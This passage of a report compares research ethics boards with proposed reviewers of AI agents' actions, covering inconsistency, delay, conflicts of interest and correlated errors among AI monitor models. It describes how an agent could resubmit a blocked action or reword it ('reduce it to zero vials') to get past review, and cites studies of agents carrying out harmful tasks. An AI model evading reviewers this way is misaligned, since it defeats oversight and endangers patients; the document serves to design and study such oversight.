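Some variation between boards is easy to defend. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* says that a Canadian board may have to check locally whether the institution has the resources for a study and whether the study complies with provincial privacy law. A European consensus statement, *Bioethics committee approvals in multicentre laryngology research across Europe*, adds that local approval helps fit research to a country's culture and social conditions. Such local differences could explain much of the split over consent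 in PARITY, whose sites were in countries with different laws.

Local differences explain very little of the disagreement in England. The 12 committees in the disguised trial worked under the same authority and read the same application. They were not each ruling for their own hospital, because in the UK one committee's approval covers every site in a study. In the herbal medicine exercise, the committees disagreed about what "storage" means in the Human Tissue Act, but the Act applied to all of them. The animal committees are an intermediate case because they worked under the same national rules, but the first committee may have known things about the laboratory or the researcher that the second could not.

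The three refusals are easier to defend as one side of a reasonable moral disagreement. The researchers argued that doctors never asked parents to consent to either feeding practice outside a trial, and that requiring parents to opt in would leave sicker babies underrepresented. One committee replied that an opt-out would suggest to parents that the trial carried no risk. Another, which eventually approved, worried that an opt-out would give parents a "subtle push" to take part.

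But much of the variation had nothing to do with moral principle. Twelve of the 20 sleep box committees commented on typing errors, grammar, formatting or the title. In the herbal medicine exercise, 37 of the minor themes were about the participant information sheet, and more than a third of the committees raised only four of them. The committees did not necessarily disagree. Each may have run out of time (the HRA allots about 45 minutes to a study) and might have accepted the others' points if someone had raised them. Even so, the demands an applicant receives depend on who reads the form.

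A fair test of consistency in reviews of agents' actions would have to hold the local facts constant. A reviewer is being consistent if they let one hospital cancel its antidote order because a neighbouring hospital has plenty, but stop another that has no neighbour. If two hospitals in the same position get different answers, the reviewer should be able to explain why.

### Remedies

The HRA gives committees a template with ten headings, covering matters such as scientific value, recruitment and consent. Minutes written on the template look alike, but the committees still noticed different things. Trace and Kolstoe found that committees often filed points under the wrong heading, and that some minutes recorded "no issues" under a heading and then listed an issue of that kind among the reasons for the decision.

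Giving several committees the same case is partly a way to reduce inconsistency as well as measure it. The HRA sends the results back to the committees that took part and uses them to plan training. The method has spread to Australia, and CT:IQ's *Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity Report on Findings* describes how a clinical trials body used it to see how ethics committees handle requests to share trial data. In general, the committees made different decisions about the same data, according to *Same Data, Different Decisions*, a summary by the study's funder, ARDC. Trace and Kolstoe hoped that their score would provide a baseline for testing whether efforts to reduce inconsistency work. They also suggested that a committee far out of line with the others on the same case might need training, although a committee can be out of line because it saw something the others missed.

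A precedent file would let a board look up how others had decided a similar question. The HRA has proposed a formal way to record and share past decisions, and Gale and colleagues called for a searchable store of them. Boards already use precedent informally, but usually only their own. In *Ethical challenges in global research on health system responses to violence*, committee members said they followed examples of projects they had approved before, while researchers complained that committees did not talk to each other. Following its own precedents can make a committee more consistent without reducing its differences from other committees. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* found that 82 percent of committee members and 76 percent of researchers said a committee that approves a trial should share extracts of its decision with committees at the other sites.

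The most direct remedy is to have one board review a study for all its sites. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) argued for this in the United States, citing a government finding that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". A single board also saves the time spent on repeated applications. Each study then gets only one decision, but another board might have decided differently, and Gale and colleagues observe that the UK's single-approval system largely hides this inconsistency. *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022), a trade-press article, reports that decisions can also vary within one board, for example over the wording of consent forms.

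There is little evidence about how well any of these remedies work. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) collected 198 studies of research ethics review in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* and found no controlled trial of any review procedure. The HRA could run such a trial by giving half its committees a precedent file, sending all of them the same disguised application, and comparing the verdicts.

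### Choosing a reviewer

When reviewers differ, an applicant can gain by choosing between them. One university researcher quoted in *Ethical challenges in global research on health system responses to violence* described applying to committees "where you know people to make it easy". Applying to a second committee can also be legitimate. Gale and colleagues, in line with HRA guidance, advise researchers to do so if their written defence fails. Three of the 12 committees that reviewed Gale and colleagues' trial rejected it, so after a refusal from one of those three, another committee picked at random would have had a nine in 11 chance of approving it.

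To resubmit a proposal, a research team has to prepare a new application and wait for another meeting, while an agent could resubmit a blocked action within seconds, perhaps with friendlier wording. If a reviewer blocks 80 percent of harmful actions and its mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that it blocks the same harmful action *n* times in a row is 0.8^*n*. By the fourth attempt, the action is more likely than not to have got through. With a panel that blocks 95 percent, this takes fourteen attempts. Real mistakes are not fully independent, since a reviewer who knows nothing about antidotes will miss the same danger every time, and one who knows about them will keep catching it. When mistakes repeat in this way, the principal gains more from switching reviewers than from asking the same one again.

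The obvious protection is to take the choice of reviewer away from the principal and the agent. Software could assign reviewers at random and attach any refusal to the action, so that the next reviewer saw the reasons for it. As with review tiers, the software would have to identify an action by its effect. Otherwise, an agent that was refused permission to cancel the antidote order could ask to reduce it to zero vials. A ban on resubmission would go too far, since it would make every false block permanent. An appeal to a stricter panel, with the earlier refusal on file, would let a principal get a mistake corrected without shopping for a lenient reviewer.

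Precedent and central review would also stop identical actions from getting different answers, but they change how errors are distributed. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same purchasing agent, and it proposes the same harmful cancellation of an antidote order at each one. If 100 separate reviewers each have a 95 percent chance of blocking it, about five cancellations will go through. If one reviewer decides for all the hospitals, there is a 95 percent chance that no cancellations will go through and a 5 percent chance that all 100 will. The expected number is the same, but hospitals borrow antidotes from each other, so they could cope much more easily with five hospitals lacking stock than with 100. A second reviewer would therefore need to decide some of the central reviewer's cases without seeing the first decision, especially before a ruling became a precedent.

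## Records of delay, cost and protection in research ethics review

Inconsistent decisions would matter less if review were quick and cheap, or if it clearly protected people from harm. Boards keep good records of how long reviews take, but data on what reviews cost are old and incomplete, and very little evidence shows how much harm they prevent.

### Time to approval

AAHRPP, which accredits research ethics programmes, collects approval times from its members. Its median times for 2022, listed in a quarterly report from Indiana University, were 42 days for full-board review, 18 for expedited review and 10 for exempt studies. Newer figures from single institutions are often higher. The table adds medians from Mount Sinai, a New York medical centre (*Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report*, 2025), and from a behavioural research board at the University of Michigan (2024).

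| Median days to approval | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAHRPP members, 2022 | 42 | 18 | 10 |
| Mount Sinai, January to September 2025 | 63 | 41 | not given |
| University of Michigan, fiscal 2024 | not given | 18 | 8.25 |
| University of Michigan, early fiscal 2025 | not given | 33 | 10.5 |

These numbers are hard to compare. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, notes that boards measure review time between different events and that the numbers aren't adjusted for the difficulty of the studies, so a hospital that runs risky trials will look slow. AAHRPP has since changed its definition of review time. According to the University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics*, the times AAHRPP published in September 2025 run from submission until the researcher has met every condition, so they may not be comparable with the 2022 medians.

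A single average also hides long waits. In New South Wales in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, with a range of 33 to 165, according to figures cited in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015). Committees had the applications for 45 of those days and researchers had them for the other 32, presumably while making the changes the committees wanted. The AAHRPP medians show a similar pattern, with full-board studies reaching first review after 14 days and approval after 42.

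An AI agent could cut the time spent on revisions, because it can redraft a purchase order in seconds. But it would still have to wait for a committee to meet, so a human reviewer of agent actions would have to be on call, like a duty pharmacist.

### Money and staff time

The best-known cost figures come from a 2005 study of US academic medical centres by Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues. The median cost of running the boards was $741,920, with a range of $171,014 to $4,705,333, according to *Jeremy Sugarman* (Bioethics Today). A review cost about $400 at centres that handled many studies and $600 at those that handled few. That is roughly $700 to $1,000 in today's money, so the $900 panel fee in the earlier worked example was realistic. The lower cost at busy centres is a reason for hospitals to share a panel rather than each set up its own.

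Researchers also spend time on applications, and a board's budget does not include that time. They spend more of it when a study needs approval from many boards.

### Forty-eight boards for one Irish study

*IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 years of seeking approval for IDS-TILDA, an Irish study of ageing in people with intellectual disabilities. The study recruits participants through disability services, so it needs approval from those services as well as from its host, Trinity College Dublin. For the first wave of interviews, Trinity took two months to approve the study, and the approvals from 45 other boards took 18 months.

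By the fourth wave, in 2019, there were 48 boards. The researchers sent each one Trinity's approval and a letter explaining what had changed since the last wave, and 43 accepted these in place of a new application. The wait averaged eight weeks but ranged from less than one week to 47, and six boards took 21 weeks or more. The researchers made 326 calls and emails, 70 of them to a single organisation, which wanted its own versions of the leaflets and consent forms. At one organisation, the delay meant that existing participants missed part of the study and no new ones could join.

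None of the 48 boards asked for a change to the protocol, which suggests that the later reviews added little to the first. It doesn't show that ethics review is useless, because Trinity's committee had already asked for minor amendments and most of the organisations knew the study from earlier waves. Thoroughness didn't explain the longest waits. Two boards that required a full standard application approved it in about a week, while some that accepted the letter took up to 44 weeks.

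The 43 boards that relied on Trinity's approval were also poor insurance against a mistake by Trinity, since they were likely to repeat it.

### A single board for all sites

*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes US efforts to remove this duplication. In 2016, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, said it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it paid for. A similar requirement took effect in 2020 for research supported by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). eCFR's *Cooperative Research* requires US institutions that work together on a study to rely on one board's approval for the part they conduct in the United States.

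The FDA has its own rules for research on drugs and medical devices, and it proposed a similar requirement in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). As of February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cooperative research* (1981) still allowed institutions to share a review but did not require them to.

In its analysis of the proposal, the FDA expected studies to start earlier, but nobody appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of approval times under the rules already in force. Figures from Mount Sinai give some reason to doubt that studies will start earlier. In the first nine months of 2025, studies that relied on an outside board took a median of 73 days to reach the final letter, ten days longer than studies that went to Mount Sinai's own full board. Just confirming that the hospital would rely on the outside board took a median of 31 days, which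 shows that relying on another board's decision takes work of its own. The figures cannot show that a single board is slower, because they come from one institution and the two groups of studies may differ in difficulty.

The case for a single board is still reasonable. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that review by several local boards was likely to burden multi-site research, though they noted that nobody collected evidence on this nationally. Standing agreements can reduce the paperwork. More than 1,400 institutions have joined SMART IRB, a network whose shared agreement lets one member rely on another's board. Hospitals that shared a reviewer for their agents would need to sign a similar agreement in advance, because negotiating one for each action would take longer than the review.

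### The estimate of lives lost to delay

Delay also affects the patients whom research would have helped. In 2011, Simon Whitney, a doctor, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to estimate how many of them die as a result. Their example was ISIS-2, an international trial of streptokinase and aspirin for people who had just had a heart attack. The two drugs together cut deaths from vascular causes over five weeks by 42 percent.

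The trial enrolled about 17,200 patients between 1985 and 1987, of whom 6,000 were in Britain and only 400 in the United States. British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be in a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Whitney and Schneider, following one of the trial's investigators, blamed the form for the low American numbers.

1. **Patients who could benefit.** About 760,000 Americans went into hospital with heart attacks in 1987, and about 31 percent would have been eligible for the treatment. That is 19,633 people a month.
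2. **Deaths prevented by treatment.** The drugs saved about 5.6 lives for every 100 patients treated.
3. **Months of delay.** American hospitals enrolled about 12 patients a month and British ones 177. If the Americans had matched the British number, the trial would have finished about eight months sooner.
4. **Change in practice.** Fewer than 1 percent of American cardiologists used such drugs before the results came out, and by 1998 about 76 percent of eligible patients received them, a rise of about 75 percentage points.

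The calculation, 19,633 × 0.056 × 8 × 0.75, gives about 6,600 deaths. Whitney and Schneider's figure was 6,538, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. The result depends heavily on the length of the delay, which nobody observed. The investigator's estimate of six months would give about 4,900 deaths. If American hospitals had enrolled as many patients per head of population as British ones, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, and a delay of that length would give about 16,500.

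Hunter objects that these months came from the duty to obtain informed consent, which researchers have whether or not anyone reviews their work, rather than from waiting for a board. This is a strong objection to attributing the figure to review, although some of the delay would still count if the consent form was longer than patients needed. Hunter adds that ISIS-2 was unusually successful, as Whitney and Schneider acknowledged, and no lives are lost by delaying a trial of a drug that turns out not to work.

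He also argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly falls. This is less convincing, because if every study starts two months late, researchers may finish as many studies each year as before, but patients still wait two months longer for each new treatment. An earlier Australian estimate used this reasoning. Annual cancer deaths were falling by about 360 each year, so a two-month delay would mean about 60 more deaths a year. That figure assumes that the whole improvement came from research that had to wait for review, which is unlikely.

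Delay to good research almost certainly causes some deaths, but the ISIS-2 figure is a poor guide to how many of them are due to ethics review. Whitney and Schneider said that a complete analysis should also count the lives that regulation saves. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of Whitney's later book, *From Oversight to Overkill*, the stricter US system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. This comparison requires an estimate of the deaths prevented, but there is very little evidence on which to base one.

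### Abolition or reform

In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), Schneider argued that the United States should abolish institutional review boards. He told Inside Higher Ed that they answer to nobody, follow vague principles instead of clear rules, and judge research in specialties their members do not know. He said that dealing with them can take 15 percent of a multi-site study's budget. He also said they need not explain their decisions, but federal rules require them to give written reasons when they reject a study.

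His point about incentives is more worrying for anyone designing a reviewer of agent actions. A board risks lawsuits, federal sanctions and embarrassment if it approves a study that goes wrong, but it risks little by refusing one, because the researcher will need its approval again and has to stay on good terms with it. A reviewer with no financial stake in an agent's action would face the same imbalance. The death of a poisoned patient would bring an inquiry, while probably no one would notice that the reviewer had blocked a harmless saving.

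Outright refusals are a minority of decisions in the available records, however. Nine of the 12 English committees in the disguised trial approved it, and US animal committees approved 98 percent of their own protocols in the sample described earlier. Overcautious boards may instead demand changes, which delay the researcher by several weeks but do not burden the board. A scheme for agents could counter this by having someone check a sample of refusals and required changes as well as approvals, and by publishing each reviewer's rate of false blocks.

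Schneider would replace prior approval with punishment for researchers who do wrong. He argues that doctors give unproven treatments and journalists publish damaging stories every day without asking a board. An unsigned review, Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, replies that a lawsuit comes too late for the injured person. It also questions his view that most research is safe anyway, arguing that the safety may come from researchers knowing a board will read their plans.

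Dan Markingson, who had a psychotic illness, died in 2004 after joining an antipsychotic drug trial that a board had reviewed but to which he could not properly consent. A critic can cite his death as proof that review fails, while Pacific Standard uses it to argue that review should be better. His death alone doesn't show whether a more careful board would have kept him out of the trial.

George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, accepts much of the criticism of research ethics review but does not accept abolition as the remedy. In *Research Censorship on Campus*, he proposes removing surveys and interviews of adults from review entirely and sending the riskiest research to a national board. That board would also hear appeals from local decisions and publish its reasoning so that precedent could develop. He would give members of the public a majority on local boards and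 open their meetings. His plan suits AI agents better than abolition does, because it would concentrate effort on the few dangerous cases.

### Whether review protects anyone

In January 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the two federal agencies that oversee research ethics boards had not assessed how well review protects subjects. The agencies, the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) in HHS, had not settled on a way to measure protection, and no validated measure existed.

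OHRP and the FDA also inspected few boards. The United States had about 2,300 boards, run by some 1,800 organisations. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between fiscal 2010 and 2021. At that combined rate, visiting every board once would take about 17 years. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations, for example by having enough members at its meetings, but they do not usually find out whether the subjects of its studies were any safer.

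One of GAO's four recommendations was that the agencies bring experts together to examine measures of effectiveness. HHS put the question to its advisory committee, SACHRP, which replied that existing tools, such as inspections, accreditation and training, are proxies for effectiveness (SACHRP 2023). The committee called for grants to develop better ones. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after a public meeting in October 2024 at which a panel discussed four approaches, although HHS had not adopted any new measure.

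The other three recommendations, on inspections and on the accuracy of OHRP's data, were still open in December 2025. OHRP said staff cuts had slowed its work. The FDA had calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times its current number. It chose instead to focus on boards that handle a lot of research and those it had never inspected, and was exploring whether AI tools could help it inspect more.

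Academic research has the same gap. Of the 198 studies that Nicholls and colleagues collected in 2015, 53 percent examined boards' organisation and procedures, 28 percent measured time and 12 percent measured cost. Only four studies asked research participants for their views. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none gave a measurable definition of either term.

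Only two studies followed boards' work over time. One traced the projects that a British committee had approved in the 1970s and found that 43 percent were complete and 20 percent abandoned. These figures don't show whether anyone was hurt. Another team had trouble getting ethics approval to follow up approved trials because it had not asked the trials' researchers for consent to read their applications.

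There is some indirect evidence that ethics review has benefits. Hunter cites a study of committees' decision letters, from which one can infer what harms the committees prevented. Most of these harms were fairly minor, and preventing them counts as a benefit only if the committees were right to object.

### Why there is no comparison group

For most research that could seriously hurt someone, US law forbids running some studies without ethics review to compare their injuries with those in reviewed studies, and few ethics boards would approve such an experiment. Rosenfeld adds that it would understate the benefit of review even if it were allowed, because researchers have spent their careers writing protocols that a board will accept and would probably go on doing so for a while if one board disappeared. He also thinks that injury counts are partly the wrong measure, because a board's job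 is to judge whether a risk is justified, and a justified risk can still end in harm.

Serious harm is also rare, so the experiment would have to be very large. Suppose one study in 1,000 caused a serious injury without review that review might have prevented, and review halved that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 studies with review and 47,000 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. According to GAO, about 21,000 registered clinical studies were recruiting people in the United States in October 2022.

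Agents could supply such numbers quickly. If 30 hospitals each had an agent that proposed 100 actions a day for review, they would reach 94,000 actions in about a month. The software could log every proposal, every decision and the reviewer's reasons. Hospitals could randomly assign reversible actions to review or no review. They should not let an agent take a dangerous action, such as cancelling an antidote order, without review for an experiment, but they could randomly assign dangerous actions to one of two kinds of reviewer. If a group of hospitals could not all introduce review at once, it could draw lots for which went first and use the hospitals still waiting as the comparison group.

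Some of the difficulties would remain. A refused action has no outcome, so someone would have to judge whether it would have done harm. Principals might also learn what the reviewer accepts and change their instructions to match, as researchers do with their protocols. A purchasing log would record the cancelled antidote order but not the patient who died two years later. To count that death, the hospital would have to link the log to its stock records and incident reports, and keep tracking the effects of the cancellation until well after the last vials had expired.

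## Conflicts of interest between reviewers and those they review

An experiment on reviewers would measure how often they are right, but a reviewer who does well in a trial may still approve a bad action later to keep a job or a customer. The proposal calls for a disinterested reviewer, a standard that probably no US research ethics board fully meets.

### Who pays a research board

A university or hospital earns money from the research its ethics board reviews, and it also sets the board's budget. Jonathan Green directs the office that protects research subjects at the National Institutes of Health. In *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* (2023), he gave his personal view that researchers, institutions and sponsors all want a fast review that asks little of them. Researchers who dislike a board, he said, can complain to the institution's leaders or take their grants elsewhere.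 Participants need a thorough review, but most do not know the board exists, and they have no way to hold it to account.

An independent board belongs to no research institution, but a commercial one is paid by the clients whose research it reviews. Lemmens and Freedman (2000), in *Ethics Review for Sale*, called this a structural conflict of interest. Replacing the board's members would not remove the conflict, because it comes from how the board is paid.

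Independent boards reviewed 48 percent of US research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012, according to GAO's analysis of FDA data. Private equity firms, which buy companies to resell at a profit, merged many of the smaller boards. By 2021, two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the research reviewed by independent boards, or roughly 44 percent of all the drug research in the data.

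Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed may have distracted these boards from harm to subjects. Three thought that for-profit boards might approve studies quickly to satisfy a client. Some interviewees also credited private equity with better-trained staff. The group was small, and GAO did not choose it to be representative. A press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), presented some interviewees' view that such boards are "beholden to their clients" as a finding of GAO's report.

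GAO has firmer evidence from an undercover test it reported in 2009. It invented a medical device and contacted three independent boards, one of which approved a study of the device and later closed. The test covered only independent boards, so it cannot show whether university boards would have done better. In GAO's later sample of 11 boards, four of the five attached to institutions routinely visited research sites, compared with two of the six independent boards. But none of those four made routine visits when reviewing a study for another institution, so distance may explain the gap better than profit does.

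### Disclosure and recusal

Board members can also have conflicts of their own. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed members at research-intensive US medical schools and teaching hospitals in 2005 and again in 2014. The first survey, published in 2006 and recounted in MDedge's *IRB Members and Industry Relationships*, found that 37 percent had a financial relationship with industry. The share in 2014 was 32 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

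A tie to one company matters only when the board reviews a study in which that company has an interest. According to figures that GAO cites, 20 percent of members who said they had such a conflict did not always disclose it in 2014, down from 45 percent in 2005. In 2014, 32 percent did not always leave the room and 25 percent voted, although federal rules barred them from taking part. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones could be higher.

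Harvard's *Policies regarding IRB members' industry contacts often lacking* (2009) described a study in which many boards did not require members to disclose their ties to industry. Nine of the 11 boards in GAO's sample asked for disclosure when a member joined, but only six had a process for updating it. One board also checked a public register of payments from drug and device companies to doctors, which does not depend on the member's honesty.

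Recusal works when one member has a conflict and the others do not. Green thinks members can easily identify shares in a sponsor and step aside, but that a conflict is harder to detect when the member is a colleague of the investigator. If the whole institution stands to gain, nearly every member would have to recuse themselves. The institution can send the study to an outside board, but that board then has an incentive to please the institution as its client.

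Federal rules do not require boards to manage conflicts of this kind. Ten of the 11 boards GAO studied had some procedure anyway, such as keeping people who raise research money off the board or barring members from owning shares in the company that runs it. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions or better protection.

Disclosure is also useful only when someone can act on it. In *Designing Loyalty* (2026), Genasci Smith, Wu and King point out that it helps consumers only if they have the time and skill to judge what they learn, and an alternative to choose. For example, telling a poisoned patient that the hospital paid the reviewer would not make the patient any safer.

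Green and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Conflicts of interest in institutional review boards*, would replace the present system with publicly funded, not-for-profit boards. They also want a process for hearing claims that a board's conduct harmed participants. Rosenfeld co-founded a nonprofit board, which the paper discloses as an interest. Public funding would end the boards' dependence on clients, but they would still depend on a government that pays for research and may want results sooner.

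### Who could control a reviewer of agent actions

Several parties could employ, pay, configure or dismiss a reviewer of agent actions. The table lists the errors that these parties' incentives would encourage. These are predictions, not findings.

| Who controls the reviewer | What they want | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | The savings or profit from the action | Approving too much |
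| The agent's maker | Customers who are not annoyed by refusals, and no scandals | Approving too much, except where a scandal is likely |
| The platform the agent works through | Sales, fees and data | Approving what brings it business and blocking what helps a rival |
| An insurer | Fewer claims | Blocking too much that it insures and ignoring harm that it does not |
| A public body | To avoid blame and stay within budget | Blocking too much, or approving quickly to clear a backlog |

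Control of a reviewer can also be divided among several parties, any of which could weaken it. A software company might build the pharmacy's reviewer, the hospital might pay for it, the pharmacy manager might set its thresholds, and the IT department might be able to switch it off. An employer can also keep a reviewer but ignore its refusals, as some technology companies have done with their ethics boards.

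The maker's and platform's interests can also conflict with the principal's. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other companies' websites. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives, and US law does not require agents' makers to disclose such conflicts. The paper proposes a duty of loyalty that would oblige makers and deployers to act in the user's best interests. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would similarly forbid an agent to benefit its provider at the user's expense.

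These rules would protect the pharmacy manager better than her patients. An agent loyal to her would still look for savings in her budget, and a reviewer with the same duty would have a reason to help it. A reviewer should therefore not owe loyalty to the agent's principal, even though the agent may.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The engineering standard IEEE Std 1012 distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence in the organisation that verifies software. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts this distinction to AI agents that write code. The distinction also applies to agents that take other kinds of action.

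A verifier is technically independent if it does not share the agent's conversation, reasoning or working materials. It may also run on a different model. At the pharmacy, it would look up the stock records itself instead of relying on the agent's summary.

A reviewer has managerial independence if the software that runs the agent under review cannot start, configure or stop the reviewer. For example, if a purchasing agent's own workflow decided when to ask for a review, a fault in that workflow could cause it to skip the review.

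Sion and April replace financial independence with incentive independence, meaning that the verifier's objective is not tied to the agent's success. A reviewer trained to keep orders moving would have the same incentive as the agent. Incentive independence is a sensible addition to financial independence but a poor replacement for it, because a company that sells an impartial reviewer still needs the hospital to renew its contract.

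In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) treat an auditor's independence as a matter of degree. They score who controls the auditor, giving 0 to self-review, 1 to another team in the same organisation, 2 to an outside organisation that the audited party pays, and 3 to one that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access. A university's own research board would score about 1, and a commercial board about 2.

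Similar scales measure how much technology the auditor shares with the agent and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. A regulator's auditor would therefore score 0 if it ran on the agent's model and relied on the agent's account.

An arrangement's lowest score is a useful warning, but ranking arrangements by it can mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander used assumed rates to calculate how many faults different arrangements would catch and report. For the kind of fault each handled worst, an outside firm using the agent's model family would catch and report 9 percent, compared with 52 percent for an internal team with different models, fixed checks and well-protected records. The internal team still failed their suggested minimum for high-risk uses, although an arrangement that just met it would catch and report only 46 percent. Moving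 the reviewer outside the hospital may achieve little if the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A pharmacist who fears for her job may approve the antidote cancellation even though she sees the danger. If an AI reviewer is built on the same model as the agent, it may approve the cancellation because it makes the same mistake. The reviewer gains nothing from approving, so this is not a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, but the patient is no better protected.

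The same problem limits what a hospital gains by adding reviewers. Let *n* be the number of reviewers and *ρ* the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's errors give no clue to another's, and 1 if they always err on the same actions. If each reviewer errs on a share *p* of actions, the variance of their average error is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. For independent reviewers it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The number of independent reviewers that would give the same variance is

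effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent votes, compared with about 3.6 at a correlation of 0.1. At 0.6, adding more reviewers can't raise the total above about 1.7.

The formula suits a panel that decides by majority. If any one reviewer can block an action, a harmful action goes through only when all of them miss the harm. For two reviewers, the chance of this is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the share of harmful actions each misses. If each misses 20 percent, both miss 4 percent when their errors are independent, but 13.6 percent when the correlation is 0.6.

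With more than two reviewers, the correlation between pairs is not enough to determine how many faults the whole panel will miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider nine reviewers who each miss 10 percent of faults, with a correlation of about 0.44. If some faults fool every reviewer, 4.6 percent of faults could get past all nine, but if faults merely vary in difficulty, the figure might be only 0.9 percent. Both assumptions give the same result for pairs, so a hospital that wants to know how much a large panel helps has to test at least three reviewers together.

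### How closely AI models' errors match

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not make better second reviewers for each other.

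That 60 percent is a rate of agreement, not a value of *ρ*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation.

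Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, since many of the sentences were ambiguous. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a separate task with fixed answers.

Two other papers give correlations for models from the same family and from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product data for online shops. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same factual claims, and its figures here come from probes of the models' internal activity, not from their written answers. The table shows how many independent reviewers five reviewers would be equivalent to at each correlation, according to the formula.

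| Source | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Five from one family | Five from different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.8 votes | 2.0 votes |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.6 votes | 2.1 votes |
| *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.0 votes | 2.5 votes |

In each case, using models from different families adds half a vote or less. In Kohli's tests, each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different companies. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove their shared blind spot. None of these studies measured errors in judging agents' actions, so the correlation for a purchasing decision could be higher or lower.

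AI reviewers also tend to notice the same things. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52 percent of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 percent. These figures include correct findings, so they do not measure shared errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that three AI reviewers of the same scientific paper often raised overlapping criticisms, so the second and third added little.

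English research ethics committees had the opposite problem, since they mostly noticed different things. This is unfair to applicants, but it makes a second human reviewer more useful. Kohli estimated that ten people's votes on the sentence tasks were equivalent to four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provided.

### When the same model is still worth asking

Sion and April tested a fresh session of the same model and a different model as verifiers of AI-written code, in a study with preregistered main hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small software services and tests for them. The AI verifiers then wrote their own tests, and Sion and April measured how many of 46 planted faults each set detected. The original tests detected 85 percent on average, and tests from a fresh session of the same model detected 95 percent. Tests from GPT-5.5, made by another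 company, detected 85 percent.

A fresh session helped, and another company's model added nothing. But the fresh session did extra work, which may explain part of its gain. The comparison used only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5's result may also reflect its skill at writing tests rather than its independence.

*SEAM* (2026) tested three models, in five configurations, as agents that operate a computer through its screen. On each harmful task, the same model also answered a separate question about whether to stop or proceed. The model's separate answer was "stop" for 53 to 88 percent of the harmful actions the agents took, depending on the configuration. A reviewer built on the agent's own model could have blocked more than half of these actions if software had enforced its answer.

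The errors were still related. As an agent, one configuration carried out 68 percent of the harmful tasks that it said to stop as a reviewer, and 95 percent of those it said to allow. The reviewer was therefore more likely to allow a harmful task if the agent would carry it out. These figures cover only harmful tasks, so they do not show how many harmless actions the reviewer would have blocked.

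A model may also be lenient towards work it recognises as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. Hiding which model wrote a plan should reduce this bias, but a reviewer that uses the same model would still have the same gaps in knowledge.

### What public designs reveal

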